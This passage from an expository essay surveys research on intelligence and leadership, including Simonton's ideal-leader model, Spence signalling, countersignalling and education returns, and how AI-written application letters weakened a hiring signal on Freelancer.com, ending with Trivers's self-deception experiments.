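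These groups could tell who knew the most, and they trusted that person with a job where knowledge would win money, but they did not see that person as more important in general. Brand and Mesoudi suggest that prestige may be specific to a field, so that a good chess player has prestige in a chess club regardless of what they know about other subjects, or that it may change too slowly for one quiz to affect it. Either way, a group can give an able person a particular task without giving them wider authority.

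### Leaders in 59 societies

Students and quiz teams in rich countries are an unrepresentative sample of humanity. In *Universal and variable leadership dimensions across human societies*, Garfield, Syme and Hagen instead studied what anthropologists had written about leaders in 59 mostly nonindustrial societies. They checked 1,212 passages from 321 documents for evidence of 109 features, including leaders' qualities and actions, and what leaders and followers gained or lost.

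Leaders were described as knowledgeable or intelligent in 81% of the societies studied, compared with 66% for wealthy, 61% for generous and 31% for feared. Knowledge or intelligence was also one of nine features that were common everywhere and varied little by region, livelihood, type of group or the leader's sex. The Pawnee of the North American plains, for example, chose chiefs from certain families but expected them to be humble, generous and wise.

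These percentages include any society where even one passage mentions the feature, and an anthropologist who left a feature out may not have thought it worth writing down. The category is also much broader than what IQ tests measure, since it includes wisdom, special education and secret knowledge. The survey has no comparison group of ordinary people, who might also have struck an anthropologist as knowledgeable. It is good evidence that people nearly everywhere associate leadership with knowing things, but it can't show how much a little more intelligence improves someone's chances of becoming a leader.

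Fear is also more important than the figure of 31% suggests, because leaders in 59% of the societies could force people to obey. Leaders can also use knowledge to coerce people. About 8% of the passages describe shamans or other leaders with supposed supernatural powers, who healed people and held rituals but were also feared. In the Trobriand Islands, off New Guinea, chiefs held power by having the district's best sorcerers punish people for them, even though the special knowledge belonged to the sorcerers. Someone who believed himself under a death spell might sicken from terror.

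Cases like these persuaded Garfield, von Rueden and Hagen that two routes were too few. In *The Multi-Capital Leadership Theory* (2025), they propose that leaders draw on four kinds of resource. Material resources include land, livestock and money. Social resources are allies, contacts and reputation. Bodily resources include strength, height and health. Mental resources include intelligence, but also expertise, personality, skill in public speaking and supposed supernatural powers. A leader can use any of the four to help or hurt people, and often does both at once, for instance by punishing a thief.

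The theory is most useful for working out when intelligence should matter. Garfield and colleagues went back to the 1,212 passages and compared seven kinds of leadership. Mental resources came up most often when leaders were giving advice, settling disputes, punishing people or leading rituals. Wealth and social ties featured more prominently when leaders were sharing out goods or organising joint work. The researchers expect mental resources to be especially valuable in large or complex groups, where decisions are difficult and mistakes have serious consequences.

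Leadership can also be seen as a kind of market, in which followers put up with a leader's privileges in exchange for something they need. A leader's influence therefore depends partly on whether someone else could provide it. A village will put up with more from the only person who can settle land disputes than from one of ten who can. Followers can also misjudge what they are getting. When they can't tell who is able, they rely on cues such as confidence or a title, and existing leaders can influence which abilities the group thinks are important.

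A weakness of the theory is that it can fit almost any result. If a strong man leads one village and a wise woman leads the next, researchers can use the theory to attribute the difference to local needs. The researchers who proposed it present their predictions as a flexible starting point, and they illustrate the theory with the same passages that helped inspire it. But there is independent evidence that several resources count. Among the Tsimane, who farm and forage in the Bolivian Amazon, the strongest predictors of political leadership for both men and women were body size and strength, formal education and the number of people someone cooperated with.

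### Coalitions against would-be dominators

A chimpanzee who can beat every other member of its group in a fight still has to worry about two of them attacking together. Humans are far better at ganging up. Zeng and colleagues describe how many hunter-gatherer communities deal with a member who tries to dominate the rest. People first criticise him, then make fun of him. If he carries on, they may shun him or drive him out, and in extreme cases they kill him. They also watch for early signs, so someone who gives orders or takes too much meat can get into trouble before threatening anybody.

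Language makes this easier, since people can compare complaints and agree on a plan while the bully is away. Weapons also help, because killing a strong man with bare hands is dangerous, while hunters already know how to lay an ambush and can shoot him with a poisoned arrow at little risk. Ordinary people can also leave. Marriage, trade and shared rituals gave hunter-gatherers relatives and partners in other bands, so leaders who demanded too much might lose all their followers. Those who stay can refuse to help with the hunting or the fighting.

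These customs restrict some kinds of leader more than others. Garfield and colleagues found that hunter-gatherer leaders were especially likely to lack coercive authority, and that humility best predicted this lack. Such leaders can still have plenty of influence by giving good advice, so these communities allow leadership through prestige while restricting leadership by force. This may help clever people, because a strong man can't simply take over. But it also limits what they can do with their influence, since followers who came for advice can stop taking it.

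A clever plotter might try to divide opponents or hide the plan so that no coalition forms. That should be harder when everyone talks to everyone else, because the plotter has to keep many people from sharing what they know, and any one of them can warn the rest.

Dominance still exists among people, however. Babies under a year old already expect the larger of two characters to get its way, which suggests that the psychology of dominance develops early. Zeng and colleagues also point out that prestige can turn into dominance. People gather round someone they respect, and this coalition can punish its own disloyal members or threaten outsiders. In societies with property laws and formal offices, prestige can bring wealth or a post, and both give the holder ways to coerce people. This is probably the most important way for an able person to get power that others can't easily take back. Followers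 give their support freely at first, but if they later regret it, the leader may already command an army or employ many people.

### When a leader is too clever for the group

The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton (1985) worked out some conditions under which the most able person in a group would not be the most influential, even if the group wanted able leaders. Antonakis and colleagues, who later tested the idea, describe how he developed the argument through a series of models.

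Suppose intelligence within a group follows a bell curve. Let *z* be how far the leader stands above the group's average, in standard deviations (SD), and let Φ(*z*) be the share of the group who score lower than the leader. In the simplest model, people follow anyone who is better than they are at solving problems, so the leader's influence is Φ(*z*). Influence keeps rising with intelligence but by smaller and smaller amounts, from 50% for an average person to 84% at 1 SD and 98% at 2 SD.

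Simonton then added the requirement that followers understand what the leader is talking about. A very clever leader may propose complicated solutions, use difficult language and seem remote. In the model, people who score more than 1 SD below the leader can't follow. The leader therefore influences only those who are less able but close enough to understand, whose share of the group is

Φ(*z*) − Φ(*z* − 1)

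This is largest at *z* = 0.5, where it comes to 38%. A leader at that level has a problem, though, because 31% of the group are cleverer still and can pick holes in the leader's ideas. Simonton's next step was to subtract these critics, whose share is 1 − Φ(*z*):

influence = [Φ(*z*) − Φ(*z* − 1)] − [1 − Φ(*z*)] = 2Φ(*z*) − Φ(*z* − 1) − 1

| Leader's position relative to the group average | Less able members who can follow | Members able to criticise | Influence (difference) |
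|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 34% | 50% | −16 |
| 0.5 SD above | 38% | 31% | 7 |
| 1 SD above | 34% | 16% | 18 |
| 1.2 SD above | 31% | 12% | 19 |
| 2 SD above | 14% | 2% | 11 |
| 3 SD above | 2% | 0.1% | 2 |

To find the exact peak, imagine making the leader very slightly cleverer. The leader overtakes a few people, in proportion to the height of the bell curve at *z*, which is φ(*z*). Each of them counts twice, because the group loses a critic and the leader gains a follower. At the same time, a few people at the bottom of the leader's range stop being able to follow, in proportion to φ(*z* − 1). Influence stops rising when the losses equal the gains:

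φ(*z* − 1) = 2φ(*z*)

For a bell curve, φ(*z* − 1) divided by φ(*z*) is e^(*z* − 0.5). Setting this equal to 2 and taking logarithms gives

*z* = 0.5 + ln 2 ≈ 1.19

The ideal leader's IQ is therefore about 1.2 SD, or 18 points, above the group's average. That is about 118 in a group that averages 100 and about 128 in a group that averages 110, so a person who is too clever to lead a factory floor might be right to lead a laboratory.

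The peak depends on the assumption about understanding. If the leader could make any idea clear to anyone, the term Φ(*z* − 1) would disappear and influence would be 2Φ(*z*) − 1. Influence would then keep rising with *z*, from 0 for an average leader to 68% at 1 SD, 95% at 2 SD and 99.7% at 3 SD.

In an intermediate case, a leader can explain things to people up to *g* standard deviations below them. By the same reasoning, influence then peaks at *g*/2 + (ln 2)/*g*. For *g* = 2, the best position is 1.35 SD, hardly different from before, but influence at the peak is 57% instead of 19%. In this model, learning to explain things to a wider range of people raises influence far more than any increase in intelligence.

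Simonton assumed that leaders would not simply talk down to their audience, because less able listeners might feel patronised and cleverer ones might think the leader unsophisticated. Some people do avoid both problems. A good teacher, for example, can be clear without annoying the best students.

A more serious problem for Simonton's model is that people often follow advice they don't understand. Patients take pills without knowing the chemistry, because the last ones worked or because other people trust the doctor. The theory of prestige is largely about this sort of deference, in which a learner copies a successful hunter without knowing why the method works. Simonton's model fits situations where a leader has to win people over by argument, such as a committee meeting, but it fits less well where followers can see results. It also treats everyone cleverer than the leader as an opponent,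 when some of them may be glad to let someone else lead.

### Testing the model on managers

Antonakis and colleagues tested the prediction on 379 middle managers in 30 countries, most of them from seven multinational companies. The largest group worked in Switzerland. The researchers collected ratings from 2,905 people, about eight for each manager, mostly subordinates but also colleagues and the manager's boss. The companies' personnel offices supplied the raters' names so that managers couldn't pick people who admired them. Managers took the Wonderlic, a 12-minute test of general intelligence, and averaged about 111 on an IQ scale.

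The raters answered questions about ten kinds of behaviour that people associate with good leadership, such as inspiring others, setting a strategy and helping staff get past obstacles. For eight of the ten, ratings rose with the managers' intelligence, levelled off and then fell. The average peak was at an IQ of about 120. This was within the margin of error of the researchers' prediction of 124, which was 18 points above the average IQ of 106 they assumed for the people being led. They also expected bad leadership to be least common near the peak, but found no clear relationship between bad leadership and intelligence.

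Adding intelligence as a straight-line effect explained only about half a percentage point more of the variation in ratings than personality, age and sex already did. Allowing the line to bend explained another 3.4 points. If the curve is real, studies that look only for a straight line, including many of those Judge and colleagues pooled, will underestimate how much intelligence matters to people's opinions of their leaders.

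The main reason to doubt the curve is the small sample. Only 171 managers had complete data, because some training sessions had no time for the intelligence test. The average and spread of the scores suggest that only about 38 of these managers were above the peak, and about 10 had an IQ above 130. The claim that ratings *fall* for very clever managers depends on these few dozen people. Antonakis and colleagues also fitted a parabola, which has to turn down somewhere, so it might show a decline even if the true relationship rose and then went flat.

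The equations also had nearly 40 predictors, most of them adjustments for company, country and year. With only 171 people, that many predictors can produce a pattern by chance. The researchers checked for this and found that the curve became clearer when they removed the adjustments, and remained when they left out the manager with the most extreme score. They also predicted each manager's ratings from the data on all the others, and the errors were 11% larger when they ignored intelligence. I would therefore trust the levelling-off more than the decline, but neither very much until someone repeats the study with a larger sample.

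Even a solid peak at 120 would only weakly support Simonton's exact formula, because several reasonable guesses about the raters' intelligence lead to a prediction near 120. Nobody tested the raters, so their average of 106 is a guess, and with an average of 102 the prediction would have been 120. People in the same workplace probably also differ less than the general population. If their IQs had a spread of 10 points instead of 15, and people could still follow a leader 15 points above them, the formula would put the ideal leader only 12 points above the average, at 118.

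The study also measured what people thought of their managers, not whether the cleverest managers made better decisions or more money for the company. Antonakis and colleagues think that intelligence may matter a great deal for objective results and in senior jobs. They point out that people in the top 1% of ability are over-represented among the chief executives of America's 500 largest companies. The pay of Swedish chief executives also showed no sign of levelling off at high test scores. Unlike subordinates, who mostly see how the boss behaves in meetings, a board can look at profits.

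American presidents are an extreme case of the difference between being good at a job and being popular enough to get it. Antonakis and colleagues report that presidents' estimated intelligence correlates at 0.55 with historians' ratings of their performance, yet the brightest presidents won their elections by the narrowest margins. The psychologist Cecil Gibb made a similar point in 1969, writing that "the crowd prefers to be ill-governed by people it can understand". The figures cover only about 40 men, and researchers estimated their intelligence from historical records, so a president who did well may seem more intelligent in hindsight.

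## How people signal ability, and when the signals fail

A group can only reward ability that it notices. The quiz teams in Cornwall tended to pick their best scorers for the bonus round, but their members already knew one another. Employers, voters and new acquaintances know much less about the people they judge. They can't directly see how well someone reasons, so they have to infer it from a signal, meaning a visible act or trait such as a degree or a quick reply in conversation.

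Claiming to be clever is a poor signal, because a dull person can make the claim just as easily. A signal carries information only if something stops less able people from copying it.

### Spence's model of schooling

Spence (1973) showed in *Job Market Signaling* how schooling could sort workers by ability even if it taught them nothing. Suppose half of all workers produce 1 unit of value each and the other half produce 2. Employers can't tell them apart before hiring, so they pay each worker what they expect that worker to produce. The burden of schooling of length *y*, counting money, time and boredom, is *y* for a less able worker and *y*/2 for a more able one.

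Now suppose employers believe that anyone with at least *y*\* of schooling produces 2 and everyone else produces 1. Workers will then get exactly *y*\* or none, since any other amount costs more without raising their pay. A less able worker earns 1 without schooling and is left with 2 − *y*\* after paying for it, so he stays out if

2 − *y*\* < 1, which means *y*\* > 1.

A more able worker goes to school if

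2 − *y*\*/2 > 1, which means *y*\* < 2.

Any required length of schooling between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups. At 1.5, a less able worker who went to school would be left with 0.5, so he skips it and gets 1, while a more able worker goes and is left with 1.25. Employers find that their belief was right, so they keep the same requirement for the next year's applicants.

This sorting can leave everyone worse off. If nobody went to school, employers would pay everyone the average, 1.5, which is more than either group has left after schooling costs when the schooling requirement is 1.5. But an able worker can't gain by skipping school alone, because employers would take him for a less able worker and pay him 1. Able workers do gain from the sorting if they are rare enough. If only a fifth of workers are able, everyone would earn 1.2 without schooling, while an able worker who meets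 a requirement of 1.1 has 1.45 left after schooling costs.

The requirement is also partly arbitrary, since 1.9 sorts people no better than 1.1. Spence pointed out that employers could end up expecting 1.1 from men and 1.9 from women, even if the two groups had the same abilities and costs. Able men would keep 1.45 after costs and able women 1.05, and nothing the employers observed would contradict their beliefs.

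Schooling stops signalling ability when it becomes cheap enough for everyone to get it. Suppose it becomes ten times cheaper and the requirement stays at 1.5. A less able worker can now pay 0.15 to earn 2 instead of 1, so he goes to school too. Employers discover that workers with schooling produce 1.5 on average, and cut their pay to that. If employers treat a missing qualification as a bad sign, everyone still pays for school, because skipping it would save a worker 0.15 but lower his pay by 0.5.

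Employers could separate the groups again by requiring more schooling. At the new costs, any length between 10 and 20 would work, provided schooling still costs the less able more. If it costs both groups the same, any requirement that deters the less able will also deter the more able.

### Do honest signals have to be wasteful?

In 1975 the biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed a similar idea about animals, which he later called the handicap principle. A peacock's huge train seems likely to make survival harder, and Zahavi argued that peahens can trust it as an honest signal for that reason, since only a male in excellent condition could bear such a burden. After the biologist Alan Grafen published a supporting model in 1990, the principle became the standard textbook explanation of honest signals, and other researchers applied it to human generosity, monuments and religious rituals.

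Penn and Számadó (2019), in *The Handicap Principle*, argue that Grafen misread his own model. In Grafen's model, a male in poor condition loses more from each increase in display than a male in good condition does. A weak male who grew a large ornament would lose more than he gained, so he doesn't bluff. A strong male wastes nothing, because he invests only as much as benefits him. Számadó, Zachar and Penn (2025), in *A general signalling theory*, conclude that signals are honest because cheating harms the cheater, and that an honest signaller may suffer no net loss.

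The same thing can happen in Spence's example. Suppose able people enjoy school enough that it costs them nothing, while it still costs the less able *y*. Any schooling requirement above 1 then keeps the less able out, and the able keep their full wage of 2.

Számadó and colleagues also find no clear evidence that costlier signals are more reliable, even for the peacock's train. They want biologists to abandon the handicap principle. Some biologists use "handicap" only as a name for Grafen's model, so part of the quarrel is about words. But the critics' logical point is sound, and it matters for human ability. A mathematician who solves a hard problem at the blackboard wastes almost nothing, and the audience is convinced because most people couldn't do it. Burning money would be more wasteful but would show only that the mathematician had money.

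### Conspicuous consumption

People sometimes show their wealth through spending that is close to pure waste. In *The Theory of the Leisure Class* (1899), the economist Thorstein Veblen described how the rich gained respect through "conspicuous consumption", the visible use of expensive goods. Since fine food, drink and clothes were evidence of wealth, failing to consume enough of them became a mark of inferiority. Even drunkenness could bring some honour where drink was expensive. A very rich man couldn't consume enough by himself to show how rich he was, so he gave feasts and kept servants in livery. He also had to learn to tell good wine from bad, which took time that a working man didn't have.

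It is hard to prove that people buy such goods for the status, because someone who buys a Ferrari might just like fast cars. In *Status Goods*, Bursztyn, Ferman and colleagues (2017) tested for this motive using an Indonesian bank's platinum credit card, which normally required an income of about $35,500 a year. They offered 835 customers an upgrade, either to the platinum card or to a plain-looking card with all the same benefits at the same price. About 21% of those offered the platinum card accepted, compared with 14% of those offered the plain one. Among customers who already had a platinum card and used it in restaurants, 48% were giving up discounts or cash back they could have had from another card in their wallet.

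A platinum card signals income, which is only moderately related to intelligence. Carrying one requires money, which people can inherit without being clever and which some clever people lack. If onlookers treat wealth as a sign of ability, they will often give status to the wrong person.

### Why the ablest may not show off

People with old money often look down on flashy spending, and the best students may be embarrassed to answer an easy question. In *Too cool for school?*, Feltovich, Harbaugh and To (2002) call this countersignalling and show that it can be a rational way to display confidence.

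In one hypothetical job interview, the weakest applicants are worth 400 to the employer, the middling ones 700 and the best 900. The best and middling applicants had good school grades, and the weakest would risk getting caught if they lied about theirs. The employer will also hear from each applicant's former boss, who always praises the best, always criticises the weakest, and is equally likely to praise or criticise the middling ones.

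Suppose the employer assumes that only middling applicants mention their grades. A middling applicant who mentions them gets 700. One who keeps quiet is equally likely to be taken for one of the best or one of the weakest, and so gets (900 + 400)/2 = 650 on average. The best applicants can count on a good reference, so they get 900 by keeping quiet and would get only 700 by mentioning their grades. Only middling applicants therefore mention their grades, as the employer assumed.

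To see whether people would learn to countersignal, Feltovich and colleagues ran a game with groups of 16 students, who drew slips of paper assigning them a high, medium or low skill level. Each student chose whether to get a "good grade", and a computer set their pay from the grade and a test result. In one version the test was informative, and the theory predicted that high-skill players would countersignal by forgoing the good grade. In the other the test result was pure chance, and the theory predicted that they would choose the good grade. By the last three rounds, high-skill players chose it 56% of the time in the first version and 95% in the second, compared with predictions of 0% and 100%.

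The players moved in the predicted direction even though the rules gave high-skill players a small bonus for good grades. But their behaviour was still far from the prediction, and the four groups playing the countersignalling version differed a lot from one another. The experiment also can't show whether human employers would interpret silence correctly. Countersignalling requires an audience with some other source of information, so a physicist who turns up to a lecture in a torn jumper may just look scruffy unless they are already famous.

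### Simler and Hanson on hidden motives

In *The Elephant in the Brain* (2018), the writer Kevin Simler and the economist Robin Hanson argue that signalling explains a large part of ordinary life, including much of schooling, conversation and charity. They think people hide their signalling motives from themselves as well as from others.

Simler and Hanson compare what people do with what they would do if the official motive were the real one. If students mainly wanted to learn, more of them would sit in on lectures at great universities without enrolling, and fewer would cheer when a teacher cancelled a class. If people talked to exchange information, they should be keener to listen than to speak, but they compete to speak. Simler and Hanson suggest that speakers are advertising themselves as useful allies. A good remark on a topic the speaker couldn't have predicted is hard to fake, so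 conversation tests knowledge and quick thinking fairly well. Donors seldom check how much good their money does, and they give more when others are watching, which makes more sense if they want to look generous.

These comparisons are suggestive, but most have other explanations. Donors may not check because checking is tedious, or because it never occurred to them that charities differ much. People may talk because it is fun or helps them think. A behaviour can also send a signal without that being its purpose. Someone may train as a surgeon to treat patients, and others will still conclude that she is clever. The theory is also flexible enough to explain both boasting and modesty after the fact, by calling one a signal and the other a countersignal. To test it, we need cases where signalling and the official motive predict different things, as Bursztyn and colleagues had with their two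 cards. Economists have found some for schooling.

### How much of the return to education is signalling?

The economist Bryan Caplan, in *The Case Against Education* (2018), estimates that signalling accounts for about 80% of the extra pay that education brings. A large part of his argument is that finishing a degree raises pay far more than an ordinary year of study does, although students presumably don't learn several times as much in their final year. But people who drop out just before the end may differ from those who finish in ways that employers would notice even without the degree, such as health or persistence.

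Damon Clark and Paco Martorell (2014) compared American students who barely passed their high-school exit exams with students who barely failed. Those who passed had nearly the same skills as those who failed, but were much more likely to get a diploma. The two groups later earned about the same, so the diploma itself seems to have had little signalling value.

Other evidence favours signalling. Suppose a law makes the weakest students stay in school for an extra year. If schooling is a signal, students who were already staying longer will want to stay even longer to distinguish themselves from the weakest. The law should have no effect on them if schooling only builds skills. Kevin Lang and David Kropp (1986) found the pattern predicted by signalling after American states raised their school-leaving ages, although something else could have raised attendance at the same time.

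Gaurab Aryal, Manudeep Bhuller and Fabian Lange (2022) tried to measure directly how much of the return to schooling comes from signalling, using a Norwegian reform that lengthened compulsory schooling in different places at different times. Employers learn what workers can do as the workers gain experience, so any pay that depends on the signal should fade over a career. They attributed about 70% of the return to higher productivity and 30% to signalling. The reform mainly affected people with little schooling, and signalling may account for more of the return to a university degree. Still, 30% is a better starting point than 80%, because Aryal and colleagues estimated it from a change that students didn't choose.

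### Why status contests can absorb ability

Even when a signal sorts people correctly, the people it favours can gain more than society does. In Spence's model, able workers pay to stand out and get higher wages, but they produce no more than before. In a lecture on Spence, the economist David Autor (2016) describes this as a case where a market can produce too much information, because people will pay to reveal things that aren't worth the cost.

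The problem is worse when people compete for rank, because only one person can be first. A standard formula for such contests comes from the economist Gordon Tullock. Suppose two people compete for a position worth 900 to either of them. They spend *x*₁ and *x*₂ on the contest, and their abilities, *a*₁ and *a*₂, multiply the effect of what they spend. The first person's chance of winning is

*a*₁*x*₁ / (*a*₁*x*₁ + *a*₂*x*₂).

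Each contestant adds effort until one more unit would raise the expected prize by only one unit. Both then exert the same effort, 900 × *a*₁*a*₂ / (*a*₁ + *a*₂)².

| Abilities | Each person spends | Chances of winning | Average gain after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 225 | 50% and 50% | 225 and 225 |
| 2 and 1 | 200 | 67% and 33% | 400 and 100 |
| 2 and 2 | 225 | 50% and 50% | 225 and 225 |

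If one person's ability doubles while the rival's stays the same, that person gains 175. If both double, neither gains anything, and they still use up half the value of the prize fighting over it. Ability can therefore be very useful to each person in a contest, even though raising everyone's ability doesn't help the group.

In a second experiment, Bursztyn and colleagues offered people who already had platinum cards a more expensive "diamond" card with no extra benefits. When they told customers, truthfully, that the bank had begun giving platinum cards to people on lower incomes, the share who wanted the diamond card rose from 22% to 41%. Only 93 customers took part, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But the platinum card lost some of its appeal because more people could have one, even though its benefits hadn't changed.

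Real contests are often less wasteful than this. A donor showing off at a charity auction may still pay for a hospital ward, and scientists competing for fame make discoveries. Sorting people also has some value, as Spence acknowledged, when it puts them in jobs that suit them. Rank is zero-sum, so everyone else benefits only from what the competitors produce while competing.

### When AI makes the signal cheap

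Veblen thought English spelling was a good test of learning because it was so irrational. In a passage reproduced on the Fordham University website, he notes that it takes a long time to learn and that mistakes are easy to spot. Spellcheckers have since made correct spelling almost effortless, and chatbots such as ChatGPT have done the same for writing whole letters.

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied what this did to hiring on Freelancer.com, a website where employers post small jobs and workers apply with a price and a short letter. Galdin told the Tuck School of Business that employers there can get around 60 applications within minutes. The data cover about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and the site added its own tool for writing applications in April 2023.

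Galdin and Silbert had an LLM score the letters from 0 to 18, mainly on how well each one fitted the particular job. If a letter was almost entirely copied from the same worker's other applications, they gave it no credit for fit. They also estimated effort from how long a worker took to apply after first opening the job post, which averaged about a minute and a half before ChatGPT.

Before ChatGPT, an application letter one standard deviation better raised a worker's chance of being hired as much as lowering their bid by $25.67, when the average bid was about $149. Employers favored letters that showed the worker had read the job post, while general polish made no clear difference. They had good reason to value better letters, because workers wrote them by spending more time, and among those hired, each extra point on the letter went with a 1.7 percentage point higher chance of finishing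 the job with a five-star rating.

By 2024 a better letter was worth only $14.85, and it no longer predicted a good result. Letters written with the site's AI tool scored 11.9 on average, compared with 5.2 for letters before ChatGPT. Among the AI-written letters, those that took more time tended to score lower. Effort still predicted good work, but employers could no longer judge effort from the letter. The later results on job quality come from only 1,659 hires, though that is enough to rule out a link between letter quality and job quality as strong as the earlier one.

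To estimate who loses, Galdin and Silbert modelled the pre-ChatGPT market and simulated what would happen if employers could learn nothing from letters. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers in the bottom fifth 14% more often. "Ability" here means a worker's value to the employer, inferred from prices and effort, so it isn't a measure of intelligence. Abler workers tended to need higher pay, so they struggled to compete on price alone. The main effect was on who got the work, since total gains to workers and employers fell by only about 1%. These figures describe an extreme case, because real letters still had some influence on hiring in 2024.

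The benefit to applicants who use AI is less clear. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, also used data from Freelancer.com and found that workers with access to the writing tool got more replies from employers, and that weaker writers' letters improved most. In *Labor market signals* (2026), by contrast, LLMs improved weaker applicants' letters but didn't get them more interviews. The improvements were mostly in standard passages that recruiters cared little about. When recruiters learned that applicants were using LLMs, they valued good letters written by people more.

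The economist Bo Cowgill argues in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, an episode of the podcast Empiricrafting, that AI can make differences in skill easier to see as well as blur them. This could happen if using AI improves the most skilled people's work more than everyone else's. A difficult project might leave much more room for that than a short cover letter does.

Employers on Freelancer.com seem to have turned to workers' track records instead. Galdin and Silbert estimate that a reputation one standard deviation better was worth as much to employers as a price cut of about $28 before ChatGPT and $46 in 2024. But in their model, reputation and the other visible facts about a worker, such as country, explained only about 3% of the differences in ability. An able newcomer has no track record, and could once make up for that by writing a good letter.

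## How self-deception helps people persuade others

A worker with no track record can still tell an employer that she is good at the job. The employer knows that anyone can say so, and will look for signs of doubt in her face and voice. If people can't easily hide such signs, she will be most convincing when she believes what she is saying, whether or not it is true.

### Trivers's theory

In 1976 the biologist Robert Trivers suggested that people deceive themselves to deceive others better. Flattering beliefs are common. For example, 94% of college professors think they do above-average work, according to PsyPost's *Why are people overconfident so often*. Psychologists usually explained such beliefs by saying that they feel good. But feeling good does nothing by itself for survival or reproduction, as Scientific American's *Living a Lie* points out, and false beliefs lead to bad decisions.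 Trivers thought they must bring some compensating benefit, which came from their effect on other people.

He later developed the idea with the psychologist William von Hippel in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception* (von Hippel and Trivers, 2011). They argue that someone who sincerely believes a falsehood has several advantages over a liar. A liar may look nervous or hesitate because they have something to hide. Lying also takes mental effort, because the liar has to keep track of both the truth and the story. And people tend to punish an honest mistake less than a lie. A dealer who sells a faulty car believing it is sound will anger the customer, but probably won't be charged with fraud.

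Trivers defined self-deception strictly, as the mind preferentially keeping true information out of consciousness (quoted in Kurzban's 2012 review of Trivers's *The Folly of Fools*). Most experiments test only whether people hold a favourable false belief because of motive rather than evidence, which is a weaker condition.

Even on the weaker definition, the gain in persuasiveness has to outweigh the harm from acting on the false belief. A slight error about one's own ability does very little harm, because it changes only close decisions, where the wrong choice is almost as good as the right one. A bigger error changes more decisions, and some of them matter more, so the harm grows roughly with the square of the error. Suppose overconfidence of *b* points does harm of *cb*² and brings a social benefit of *kb*. The net benefit is

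*kb* − *cb*²

which is highest at *b* = *k*/2*c*. If *k* is 4 and *c* is 0.2, the best amount of overconfidence is 10 points. If mistakes become twice as costly, it falls to 5. Perfect accuracy is best only when *k* is zero, meaning that a person's confidence has no effect on what others think of them. On these assumptions, we should expect people to be somewhat overconfident wherever they have to win others over, and more so where mistakes are cheap.

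### An experiment with an intelligence test

Because someone who claims to be brilliant may only be boasting, the economists Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele (2019) paid people to report their private beliefs accurately. They sorted 288 people in Munich, with an average age of 23, into anonymous groups of four and gave them ten minutes to solve 15 of Raven's matrices. They then told half the participants, the contestants, that they could later earn €15 by convincing other people, face to face, that they had done well. The control group heard nothing about this.

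Everyone then stated, in confidence, how likely they were to be among the top two in their group. Each person named a probability *P*, and the computer drew another probability at random. If the computer's number was higher than *P*, the person won €3 with the computer's probability. If it was lower, the person won €3 only if they really were in the top two. For someone whose true chance of being in the top two is *p*, the overall chance of winning is

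*Pp* + (1 − *P*²)/2

which is highest when *P* = *p*, so honesty pays best.

Contestants put their chances of being in the top two at 62.0% on average, compared with 57.8% in the control group. Exactly half the participants were in the top two, so accurate estimates would have averaged 50%. Both groups were overconfident, and the prospect of persuading someone seems to have increased the contestants' overconfidence.

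The payment rule did little to discourage exaggeration, because overstating one's chances by *b* lowers the chance of winning by only *b*²/2. Someone who should have said 50% but said 62% would lose about 2 cents on average. But the control group faced the same rule, and the contestants had no obvious reason to boast more than the control group on a form that nobody else would see.

The evidence for the 4.2-point gap is borderline. Its 95% interval runs from just above zero to 8.4, and the gap is no longer statistically significant if we leave out one member of the control group, who gave a probability of 5%, though it would still be about 3.8 points. A follow-up experiment with 400 people is more convincing. The averages were 60.8% and 54.4%, a gap of 6.4 points with an interval of 1.8 to 10.9. Schwardmann and van der Weele looked for other motives in the follow-up, such as wanting to feel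 less guilty about lying or to enjoy the thought of a prize, and found no evidence for them.

The researchers then tested whether confidence helps people persuade. They varied confidence at random, because people who are already confident might also be better looking or more outgoing. The computer drew a coloured ball for each contestant. Contestants in the top two had a three-in-four chance of a black ball, and the others had a one-in-four chance. A black ball was therefore good news, but by chance some contestants got a misleading colour, which raised or lowered their confidence.

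The control group now played employers. Each contestant sat opposite an employer, gave in one sentence a percentage chance of being in the top two, and stayed a few seconds while the employer looked for clues. Employers earned money for judging correctly. Each extra percentage point of confidence that came from luck raised the employers' estimate of a contestant's chances by 0.32 points (interval 0.07 to 0.57).

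The employers' estimates were 5.7 points higher for contestants who had drawn a black ball than for others who had done equally well on the test. Among contestants who had drawn the same colour, estimates were only 3.9 points higher for those who were actually in the top two, and that difference could easily be due to chance. Although the employers had money at stake and were judging performance on an intelligence test, they responded to confidence and showed little sign of detecting ability.

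The advantage from self-deception was still small. The prospect of persuading someone raised confidence by about 4 to 6 points. If each of those points raised an employer's estimate by 0.32 points, the estimate would rise by only one or two points out of 100. That might decide a choice between two similar candidates, but it would rarely make a poor candidate look like a good one.

Sincerity also seems to have mattered less than Trivers's theory suggests. When Schwardmann and van der Weele controlled for the percentage each contestant said aloud, an extra point of private confidence still raised the estimate by 0.29 points, presumably through tone and expression. But at a given level of private confidence, an extra point in the spoken figure raised the estimate by about as much, 0.28 points. Contestants who simply exaggerated would apparently have gained too, which fits poorly with the theory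 that people deceive themselves because lying works badly. This comparison is less reliable than the main result, though, because contestants chose what to say.

In a third of the sessions, the employers first had three minutes of training in spotting lies, with tips about signs such as fidgeting and fast breathing. If Trivers is right, sincere confidence should matter more when listeners are good at catching liars. But contestants' private confidence had no clear effect on the trained employers (estimate −0.25, interval −0.60 to 0.10), who seemed to pick out the people who had actually done well. Schwardmann and van der Weele put little weight on this result because, by chance, very few of these contestants drew a misleading ball, which made it hard to separate confidence from performance. The evidence that confidence persuades comes from the other 96 contestants, and nobody yet knows whether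 confidence would persuade listeners who are more alert to lies.

### Choosing what to find out

People can also reach a convenient belief by not looking for evidence against it. Smith, Trivers and von Hippel (2017), in *Self-deception facilitates interpersonal persuasion*, tested this with 306 online participants, who had to write a persuasive speech about a fictional man called Mark. As Scientific American describes it, some had to make Mark sound likeable, some had to make him sound unlikeable, and others could give their honest impression. They first watched short videos about him and could stop at any point. For some viewers, the videos began with Mark returning a lost wallet and recycling, and ended with him punching a friend. Others saw his bad behaviour first.

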